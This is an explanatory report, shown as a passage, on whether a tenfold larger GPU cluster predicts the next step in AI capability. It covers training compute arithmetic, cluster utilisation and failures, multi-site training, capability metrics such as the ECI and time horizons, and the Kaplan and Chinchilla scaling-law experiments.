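# Does a tenfold larger GPU cluster predict the next step in AI capability? The record of forecasts from training compute

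## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A compute-based forecast predicts what an AI model will be able to do from the amount of calculation used to train it. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, forecasters often start with the training hardware. Developers tend to announce a new cluster of chips well before they finish the models they train on it, and outsiders can estimate the cluster's size even when almost everything else about the next model is secret. This report examines a tenfold increase, from clusters equivalent to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to clusters equivalent to about 100,000.

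The question arose in 2024, when several developers were racing to build clusters of more than 100,000 chips. Patel and Nishball (2024) argued in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that models had stalled near the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 only because they lacked compute. By September, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, put the leading clusters at 100,000 chips, with 300,000 or more planned for 2025, so the argument could soon be tested.

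### Clusters and FLOP

A training cluster is a group of AI chips, on one site or on linked sites, with a network fast enough for them to train one model together. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which multiply large grids of numbers quickly. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) points out that training a language model consists almost entirely of such multiplication. The grids are far too large for one chip.

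Patel and Nishball describe three ways of dividing training among chips, which developers usually combine. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic of every layer of the model across several chips, commonly the eight in one server. Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different chips. Data parallelism gives separate groups of chips different portions of the training text, and the groups add up their corrections to the model before the next step begins. All three require constant traffic between chips, which sit idle while they wait for data. A company's total stock of chips, scattered over many sites, is therefore a poor guide to the largest model it can train. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs usually fills a campus, since in mid-2024 no single building could take the roughly 150 megawatts of new load, and the servers alone cost over $4 billion.

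Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. A cluster's total in H100-equivalents can therefore differ from its number of physical chips. When Elon Musk set his company xAI a target of 50 million H100-equivalents, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million H100 equivalent AI GPUs* noted that the number of physical chips might be much smaller.

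A FLOP is one floating-point operation, for instance one multiplication of two decimal numbers. The word turns up in two quantities that are easy to confuse. A chip has a speed, in FLOP per second, and an H100 peaks at about 1,000 trillion of them (1e15) when it works with 16-bit numbers. A training run has a total, its training compute:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

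Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. One H100 running for a day at 40% utilisation performs 1e15 × 0.4 × 86,400 operations, or about 3.5e19 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts GPT-4's training compute at around 2e25 FLOP, which would have taken about 580,000 H100-days at that rate.

A FLOP count measures how much arithmetic a developer performed, but a badly designed run can use as many FLOP as a good one. Totals at different precisions are also not directly comparable, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers.

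### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

Pretraining is the first stage of training and has traditionally been the largest. The model receives a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make the actual next token a little more probable. After enough repetitions, the developer has a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained specifically to be useful.

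In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this stage teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant, among other things. RL also uses FLOP, so any figure for a model's training compute needs a note on whether it includes them.

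Inference is the use of the trained model. Its parameters stay fixed, but the amount of computation can vary a great deal, because a model that reasons at length before answering uses more than one that replies at once.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gives a simplified picture of how the stages of training fit together. A developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then draws out the model's latent abilities by prompting, finetuning (further training on narrower material) or RL. He acknowledges that progress in methods can blur the boundary between the stages. If the later stages mostly draw out abilities the model gained in pretraining, the size of the pretraining run largely determines how good the model can become. But if they add new abilities, a forecast based on pretraining alone will be too low.

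### Loss

Loss is the score that pretraining tries to reduce. Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the standard formula:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(right next word, given the words before it)

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word that came next in the text, averaged over all N words. For example, if a text begins "She poured the" and continues "tea into a", two models might produce these results (the numbers are invented).

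| Right next word | Model A: probability | Model A: loss | Model B: probability | Model B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| into | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| a | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Average | | 0.77 | | 0.63 |

Model B has the lower loss, so it is the better predictor. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. If it gave the right word a probability of only 1%, the loss on that word would be 4.6. Perplexity expresses the same measurement as e raised to the power of the loss. Model A's perplexity is about 2.2, so its uncertainty is on average that of an even choice between slightly more than two words. "Log-perplexity" and "cross-entropy" are other names for the loss.

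Developers measure loss on held-out text, which the model has not seen in training, and the result depends on the text they choose. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes comparison between companies difficult.

Loss also has a floor. If a document recorded the tosses of a fair coin, the best predictor would give heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of 0.69, and no amount of compute would improve on that. Ordinary language also has some of this unpredictability, but nobody knows how much. The part of the loss above the floor is called the reducible loss.

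A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that gives loss as a function of model size, data or compute. The newsletter Interconnects describes it as a regression of test loss on computing resources, with a power law as the basic curve. A common form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, E is the floor, and A and b come from the fit. Under such a law, each multiplication of compute by ten shrinks the reducible loss by the same proportion. If that proportion were a fifth (again an invented figure), a reducible loss of 0.50 would fall to 0.40, then to 0.32. Each tenfold step costs ten times as much as the one before it and takes off less in absolute terms. A small absolute fall in loss may still matter a great deal for what the model can do, and the formula is silent on that.

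### Benchmarks, the ECI and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. A typical example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 on which guessing yields 25%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting results on the test. Researchers call this saturation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which makes any single benchmark a poor measure of progress over a long period.

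The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this by stitching many benchmarks into one scale. The underlying method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles the one that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fits all of them together so that

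expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Two of the benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same gain in the index can therefore look modest or very large, depending on the benchmark reported.

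The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. The fit uses only benchmark scores. If compute were also an input, the index could not serve as independent evidence on whether compute predicts capability. The index still has the weaknesses of benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that a developer who optimises for particular tests can get an inflated score. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI.

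A time horizon expresses an AI model's ability in hours of human work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do it, then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve for the probability of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and an 80% horizon works the same way.

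A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear success criteria. METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks.

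### Three links from chips to ability

Forecasting a model's abilities from the size of a training cluster relies on three links, each of which can fail independently of the others.

The first link is from chips to training compute. Ten times the chips give ten times the compute for a model only if the developer uses all of them to train that model, at the same utilisation and for the same length of time. The developer may instead train several smaller models that are cheaper to run, or use part of the cluster to serve customers. A very large cluster may also lose more time to broken parts.

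The second link runs from compute to loss. A scaling law describes this link under the conditions in which it was fitted, but a larger run may need more good text than the developer has. The essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) adds that how faithfully a model captures its data depends on the model's capacity, its numerical precision and how well the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) works. Algorithmic progress, by contrast, lets a developer reach the same result with less compute. Effective compute accounts for this progress by multiplying training compute by the gain from it since a reference date.

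The last link is between loss and useful ability. Pachocki wants the industry to track loss, but acknowledges that it does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Nobody can tell from a loss of 0.77 alone whether a model will find the bug in a program. He also acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without changing its loss.

A forecast can therefore be right about the outcome but wrong about a link. For example, a forecaster might expect the next model to use ten times the compute of the last and so to score 70% on some benchmark. If the developer uses only five times the compute, but better methods double what each FLOP achieves, effective compute still rises tenfold. The model could then score 70% as predicted, even though the forecaster overestimated training compute by a factor of two. If methods improve more slowly next time,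 the same reasoning will produce a wrong forecast. Errors can also cancel at later links, such as when loss falls less than expected and extra RL makes up the difference.

The forecasting method determines how many of these links can be checked. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes one-step forecasts, which predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, from two-step forecasts, which first predict an intermediate measure of general ability. A one-step forecast may work well, but its success cannot show which of the links held. Two-step forecasts allow one more stage to be checked, but their intermediate measure is either a composite of benchmark scores or a competitive rating based on human judgements, so they also leave the role of loss untested.

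### Two readings of the question

"Does a larger cluster predict a better model?" can mean two things. One is whether more compute improves a model when all else is equal. An experimenter can answer that by training a series of models with the same methods on the same kind of data, changing only the scale, and measuring the results.

The other reading is whether an outsider who knows the size of the next cluster can predict the next model's capability. Between models, the developer may also change the data, the architecture, the amount of RL and the length of reasoning at inference, and may not publish any of these changes. Outsiders could therefore have a poor forecasting record even if the answer to the all-else-equal question is a firm yes.

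The developer's own forecast falls somewhere between these. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling laws (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), describes how researchers often train small models and extrapolate from them to find the best design for a large one. The developer therefore has measurements from its own training recipe that outsiders lack. Even so, studies differ in their equation, training set-up and optimisation method, and each of these can change the resulting scaling law. Such methods can be checked with a backtest, which uses smaller or earlier models to predict the already known results of larger or later ones.

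Cluster size could track capability closely even if much of the improvement came from elsewhere, because methods, data and research spending grew over the same years. The release date alone might predict capability equally well. A forecast from compute therefore has to beat one that uses only the release date to show that cluster size adds information. It also has to state how much capability will improve, since predicting only that the next model will be better hardly requires knowing the size of the cluster.

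## How much training compute a 100,000-GPU cluster provides

The link from chips to training compute is the easiest for outsiders to check, because it is mostly multiplication. They can often find the number of chips and their peak speed in announcements and data sheets, but they usually have to estimate utilisation and the length of the run.

### GPT-4 and the origin of the 10,000

OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret, so the public figures for its hardware are estimates. They trace back to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres. Its first report, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), was based on information gathered from many sources, according to Patel and Wong. Patel and Nishball, of the same firm, later estimated that the training run used 2.15e25 FLOP on about 20,000 A100s, the generation of Nvidia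 chip before the H100, over 90 to 100 days. That cluster had a peak speed of 6.28e18 FLOP per second, so it could have performed at most 5.2e25 operations in 95 days. The estimate therefore implies a utilisation of about 42%.

*GPT-4 Tokens*, a web page that reproduces SemiAnalysis material, gives the same total and duration but 25,000 chips at 32% to 36% utilisation. It attributes the low utilisation partly to failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model. The lower utilisation offsets the larger number of chips, so the two accounts do not conflict on the total. Both come from the same firm, so they are hardly independent.

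An H100 has about 3.15 times the 16-bit peak speed of an A100, so if GPT-4's cluster had 20,000 to 25,000 A100s, it was equivalent to about 6,300 to 7,900 H100s. Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* starts from 25,000 A100s and takes an H100 to be two to three times as fast, which gives 8,300 to 12,500, or roughly the familiar 10,000. Across these estimates, the step from GPT-4's cluster to 100,000 H100s is between eightfold and sixteenfold.

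### The same sum for 100,000 H100s

Patel and Nishball assume that a developer reaches 40% utilisation on H100s with 16-bit numbers and 35% with 8-bit numbers. For a run of 100 days the result is:

| | GPT-4's cluster | 100,000 H100s at 16 bits | 100,000 H100s at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 A100s | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| Peak speed (FLOP per second) | 6.28e18 | 9.9e19 | 1.98e20 |
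| Utilisation | about 42% | 40% | 35% |
| Days | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.15e25 | 3.4e26 | 6.0e26 |
| Multiple of GPT-4 | 1 | 16 | 28 |

The larger number of chips alone would provide five times GPT-4's compute. The faster chip roughly triples that, and lower precision doubles it again, for a peak speed 31.5 times as high. Slightly lower utilisation reduces the gain to 28 times, as shown in the last column.

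Whether 16 or 28 is the better figure depends on how much a model learns per 8-bit operation. Patel and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the system keeps a master copy of the parameters at 32 bits and converts them to 8 bits for the multiplications. If the model learns as much per operation this way as it would at higher precision, the developer has the full 28 times the compute. If rounding makes the model learn less, the useful gain is below 28, and possibly not far above 16.

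The utilisation figures are assumptions, and little public data exists for clusters of this size. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 43% on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384, both at 16 bits. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 55.2% for ByteDance's MegaScale system on 12,288 GPUs. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports about 54% at 16 bits and 43% at 8 bits on much smaller clusters, of 576 to 2,304 H100s, for a model the same size as the largest Llama 3 model.

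The gap between 54% and Meta's 41% partly reflects software improvements, not just the difference in scale. In the same benchmarks, utilization for a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s rose from 34% to 54% between January and December 2024 with no change of chip. For a well-run cluster of 100,000 GPUs, 40% looks like a reasonable guess, provided that coordinating the extra chips does not slow training too much.

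### Keeping the chips in step

Chips in a cluster can slow each other down because developers train large models synchronously. With data parallelism, every group of chips has to finish its share of the batch, the text that the model processes between two updates, before any group can start on the next one. The slowest group therefore limits the speed of the whole run. Patel and colleagues point out that a single chip running 10% slow makes the whole run 10% slow. At ByteDance, utilisation fell from 40% to 30% over about 11,500 steps as one chip after another slowed slightly. It recovered when the engineers removed the slow chips and restarted the run.

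Even with perfect chips there is a limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a share s of a job cannot be divided among chips, then N chips speed it up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose, as an invented example, that one part in 100,000 of the work cannot be split among chips. Then 10,000 chips do the job about 9,100 times as fast as one chip, and 100,000 chips do it 50,000 times as fast, so ten times as many chips give 5.5 times the speed.

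Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. Developers avoid much of the problem by enlarging the job, with a larger model or a larger batch, so that each chip has more to do between exchanges of data. When Meta doubled its chips from 8,192 to 16,384, it kept the batch at 16 million tokens, so each group of chips had half as much work per step, and total speed rose by a factor of 1.86 instead of 2. If every further doubling reduced utilisation by the same proportion, utilisation at 100,000 chips would be about 34%. A developer can avoid this by enlarging the batch, but beyond the critical batch size, extra text per update improves the model very little, and the additional FLOP are largely wasted even though utilisation is high.

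### Failures

In a synchronous run, one broken chip can stop all the others. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. Meta had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance. The other 419 were unplanned, about one every three hours, and Meta traced 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Problems with the GPUs and their memory caused 58.7% of the 419. Software bugs caused 54 interruptions, and network switches and cables caused 35. In six cases, a chip had produced wrong results without reporting an error.

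Earlier runs were smaller, and *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, collects figures for two of them. Dividing the total GPU-hours by the number of failures makes the runs roughly comparable:

| Run | GPUs | Recorded failures | GPU-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1 to 2 GPU failures a week | 32,000 to 65,000 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | over 40 interruptions in two weeks | under 8,400 |
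| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | about 51,000 |

The teams counted different things, and BLOOM's figure covers only GPU failures. Still, the failure rate per GPU varies so much that nobody can predict a cluster's reliability from its size. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, Llama 3's training run would have failed every half hour, about six times as often as it did.

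At Llama 3's failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 30 minutes. Patel and Nishball get a similar figure by assuming that the link between each GPU and its nearest network switch lasts five years on average. With 100,000 links, the first failure would come after about 26 minutes. The similarity is a coincidence, because their figure covers only these links, while Llama 3's rate covers every cause of failure. Switches, cables and network cards stopped Meta's Llama 3 run 42 times. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 would lose a link about every five hours, so the 26-minute estimate looks too pessimistic for links by a factor of more than ten.

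Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and of the optimiser's state. After a failure they go back to the last checkpoint and lose the work done since. In Patel and Nishball's example, the cluster saves every 100 steps and each step takes two seconds. A failure just before the next save wastes 99 steps, or a little over three minutes on 100,000 GPUs, which is 229 GPU-days. Finding the fault and restarting the job take more time. Saving more often reduces the loss, but the chips pause for every save.

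Instead of reloading a checkpoint, a spare server can recover faster by fetching the lost parameters from other chips that hold current copies. This takes about 1.6 seconds over the network, so the run loses at most one step. According to Patel and Nishball, most leading laboratories had adopted this method by mid-2024. They argue that without it, a 100,000-GPU cluster would spend more time restarting after link failures than training.

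Meta's record partly supports the worry, though not the exact claim. Llama 3's training was productive for more than 90% of the 54 days, so each interruption took up at most about 17 minutes on average. A cluster that needed 17 minutes to recover after every half hour of work would lose over a third of its time. But recovery has improved. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites 97% useful time for a three-month ByteDance run on 9,600 GPUs. This suggests that failures need not cancel much of the gain from a larger cluster, though achieving this takes a great deal of engineering and a stock of idle spare servers.

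New chips can also take time to reach their rated performance. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 faster GPUs in one rack. Patel and Nishball reported that, as of August 2025, no developer had completed a large training run on it, because the software was immature and the connections inside the rack kept failing. A count of H100-equivalents would still have included those racks as soon as they were switched on.

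### Islands, power and distance

Connecting every chip to every other at full speed would be extremely expensive at this size, so engineers divide the cluster into islands, with full bandwidth inside each island and less between them. Meta's 24,000-GPU cluster had eight islands of 3,072 GPUs, with a seventh of the full bandwidth between islands. Patel and Nishball describe a design for 100,000 H100s that has four islands of 24,576 GPUs and the same seven-to-one reduction. This works because the different ways of dividing up training need different amounts of communication. Engineers keep tensor parallelism inside a server and pipeline parallelism inside an island, so that only data parallelism uses the slower links between islands.

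The supply of power determines where a cluster this large can be built. An H100 draws 700 watts, and the rest of its server adds about 575 watts per GPU. With storage and networking, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs draws 150 megawatts. The electricity costs about $124 million a year, which is little compared with the price of the servers. The difficulty is finding a site where a utility can deliver that much power. Sudden changes in the load are also hard for the grid to handle. When Meta's GPUs all paused at once to save a checkpoint, consumption across the data centre could change abruptly by tens of megawatts.

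A developer that cannot get enough electricity at one site can train a model across several. Patel and colleagues report that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across multiple data centres, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as models trained on more than one cluster. Each site processes a share of the batch in proportion to its computing power, so a campus with 75,000 GPUs processes about three quarters as much text as one with 100,000.

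How far apart the sites can be is a matter of some disagreement. A signal takes 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, and in 2024 Patel and colleagues thought that this would be hard for ordinary synchronous training to overcome. They expected developers to synchronise distant sites less often, or to let them run partly out of step, although the second method can prevent a model from settling on good parameters. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* comes to a more relaxed conclusion. It works through an imaginary run of 5e28 FLOP on 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts in all. The steps are as follows:

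- A batch of 1.1 billion tokens, about the largest that would still be efficient for so much data, takes nearly five seconds to process.
- The signal needs only 24 milliseconds to travel round the network. Sending the corrections for a model of 72 trillion parameters takes longer, about 220 milliseconds in total on a connection of 6 petabits per second.
- Synchronisation therefore adds at most 5% to the length of the run, or five days in a hundred.
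- The network costs around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

The argument depends mainly on the large batch, because a delay of a few hundredths of a second adds little to a training step that lasts five seconds. Epoch AI has calculated a design but has not run it. The nearest test it cites is Nvidia's training of a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can get them, because long links add points of failure and permits for fibre across several states are inconvenient to obtain. Still, outsiders estimating the size of a training run can no longer safely treat the largest single site as an upper bound.

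### How fast clusters grow, and how long runs can last

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. The 16-bit speed of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold. Their power doubled every year, and their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. At these rates, a tenfold increase in speed takes two and a half years, and a tenfold increase in the number of chips takes nearly five. The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so one missing system could change these results.

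Individual increases in cluster size deviate from the smooth curve. In the dataset, the leading system in June 2024 was a Meta cluster of 24,576 H100s. Nine months later, in March 2025, it was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had about eight times as many GPUs (200,000 H100s and H200s), an estimated power requirement of 300 megawatts and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. Pilz and colleagues also found that the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs required, so a cluster's full capacity gives an upper limit on a training run's compute but a poor estimate of the compute it uses.

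Training compute has grown faster than clusters have, because runs have also become longer. Epoch AI divides the growth for leading models since 2018 like this:

| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 times |
| Training compute | 4.2 times |

The three factors multiply to less than 4.2 because Epoch AI lacks some figures for some models. Utilisation raised compute by a factor of perhaps 1.1 a year, based on only 22 models. About a third of the growth came from longer training runs, which a count of chips doesn't measure.

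That third may soon run out. A long run commits the developer to the chips and methods of the day it began, while competitors who start later can use better ones. Suppose that a model has to be ready on a fixed date. A run of length L collects compute in proportion to L, but it must start earlier, when each dollar bought less, so its value is proportional to

L × e^(−rL)

where r is the rate at which chips and methods improve. This is greatest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and that chips give 1.35 times as much speed per dollar. Then r is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or 1.40 per year, and the best length is 0.71 years. That is 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's median, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the recent trend the longest runs reach the limit around May 2027, though the interval for that date stretches from August 2025 to September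 2029.

The weak point of the limit on run length is the assumption that a developer can't bring better methods into a run already under way. If it can, it gains less by waiting, and longer runs make sense. If the limit does hold, the 4.2 in the table falls to about 2.7 unless developers add chips faster. The limit is also well above the 100 days assumed for the H100 cluster. The same 100,000 chips running for 8.6 months would deliver about 2.6 times as much compute, so an outsider who knows the exact cluster but not the length of the run can still be wrong by that factor.

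By late 2025, a cluster of 100,000 H100s was no longer among the largest. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete about 70 GPT-4-sized training runs in the time the original run took, compared with 16 for 100,000 H100s at the same precision.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* tracks the successor to Colossus, also in Memphis, through satellite images, cooling equipment and company filings. The site had an estimated 278,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, twice that in April 2026 and 1.11 million by mid-June. SpaceXAI, which earlier sources call xAI, owns it. As of August 2026, Epoch AI put the site's power at 946 megawatts and its cost at $35.8 billion, and projected 1.82 million H100-equivalents for early 2027. The filings describe roughly 440,000 physical chips, each equivalent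 to about two and a half H100s.

With 8-bit numbers and 35% utilisation, the whole site could supply about 6.7e27 FLOP in 100 days, roughly 300 times GPT-4's training compute. But Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use the site, so a single training run is unlikely to get that much.

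## Controlled experiments on how training loss falls with compute

A cluster of 100,000 H100s can supply 16 to 28 times GPT-4's training compute in 100 days. Researchers without such a cluster can experiment on small models to estimate how much that compute should lower the loss.

In these experiments, researchers train dozens or hundreds of models with one recipe (an architecture, a body of text, an optimiser and rules for its settings), varying only the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Then they fit a scaling law to the final losses and extrapolate it to sizes they have not trained. This isolates the effect of scale, but the fitted constants apply only to that recipe, so a developer who changes the data or the architecture has to fit them again.

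### How to divide compute between size and data

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They estimated the compute of each run as

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out the corrections afterwards costs about twice as much, which brings the total to six operations.

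Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell along a smooth power law as the models, the data or the compute grew. The shape of the network hardly mattered, even when the ratio of width to depth changed 40-fold. When they divided compute between model size and data in the best way they found, loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so ten times the compute lowered loss by about 11%.

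That curve has no floor, and Kaplan and colleagues knew that it had to break down somewhere. They recommended adding training text so slowly as compute grew that the predicted loss would eventually be lower than a model could reach with that amount of text. They estimated that this would happen at about 8.6e23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-4's training compute is usually estimated at 25 times that, so extending the 2020 curve to 100,000 H100s means relying on it well past the point where they expected it to fail.

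"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, and each was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were far too big for the compute spent on them. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division by three methods:

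1. They trained each of several model sizes for four different lengths of time, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6e18 to 3e21 FLOP, and spent each on models of many sizes. A model that is too small can't represent enough of the patterns in the text, and one that is too large sees too little text, so the losses form a valley with the best size at the bottom.
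3. They fitted a single formula for loss to all the results.

All three methods gave nearly the same result, that parameters and tokens should increase in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a model should therefore be about three times as large and trained on about three times as much text. The second method gave similar results on two other datasets, one of them computer code.

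Hoffmann and colleagues tested this in two ways. At 1e21 FLOP, they trained a 4.7-billion-parameter model, close to the size Kaplan's law implied, and a 2.8-billion-parameter model of their own choosing, which reached a lower loss. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of a large collection of test texts and scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%. The first comparison is cleaner because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser and stored its parameters more precisely. Those changes lowered the loss in small trial models too, so the new division of compute does not account for the whole gain.

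### Why the two experiments disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how large a correction the optimiser makes at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every run, and had taken the losses for shorter runs from partway through longer ones. The learning rate was still high at that point, so these losses were higher than they would have been with a schedule matched to the shorter length, and this made extra data look less useful than it was.

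*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) tested the explanation by reproducing the older result and then correcting one thing at a time. The exponent a in N ∝ C^a describes how fast the best model size, N, grows with compute, C. Kaplan and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.88, or 0.73 after an adjustment for batch size, while Hoffmann and colleagues had found about 0.5.

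| Correction | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 set-up | about 0.88 |
| Count the arithmetic in the model's last layer | 0.70 |
| Correct the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises | 0.60 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size | 0.52 |

The exponent reached 0.52 without any lowering of the learning rate, so the schedule was probably not the main problem. Much of the problem came from small models. The last layer makes up a large share of a tiny model's arithmetic and very little of a large one's, so leaving it out of the compute count changes the slope of the whole curve. The power laws fitted about as closely before the last two corrections as after them, so a good fit on small models is weak evidence that the curve will hold for large ones.

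### From the formula to the cluster

The formula from the third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data. A short derivation gives the rate at which the last two terms shrink with compute.

Suppose that a developer has a fixed amount of compute, so that a 1% larger model means 1% less text. The larger model lowers the second term by α per cent of its value, and the loss of text raises the third by β per cent of its value. At the best division these cancel out:

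α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two terms therefore stay in the same ratio at every budget, and must shrink at the same rate. If N grows as C^a, then D grows as C^(1−a), since their product is proportional to C. The second term then shrinks as C^(−αa) and the third as C^(−β(1−a)). For these to match, a has to equal β/(α + β), which gives

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

Hoffmann and colleagues published α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give an exponent of 0.154. The unrounded values, 0.3392 and 0.2849, give 0.155. A tenfold increase in compute then cuts the reducible loss by 30%, a 16-fold increase by 35%, and a 28-fold increase by 40%.

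The constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They had noticed that the third method's constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, whereas the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. The third method's confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

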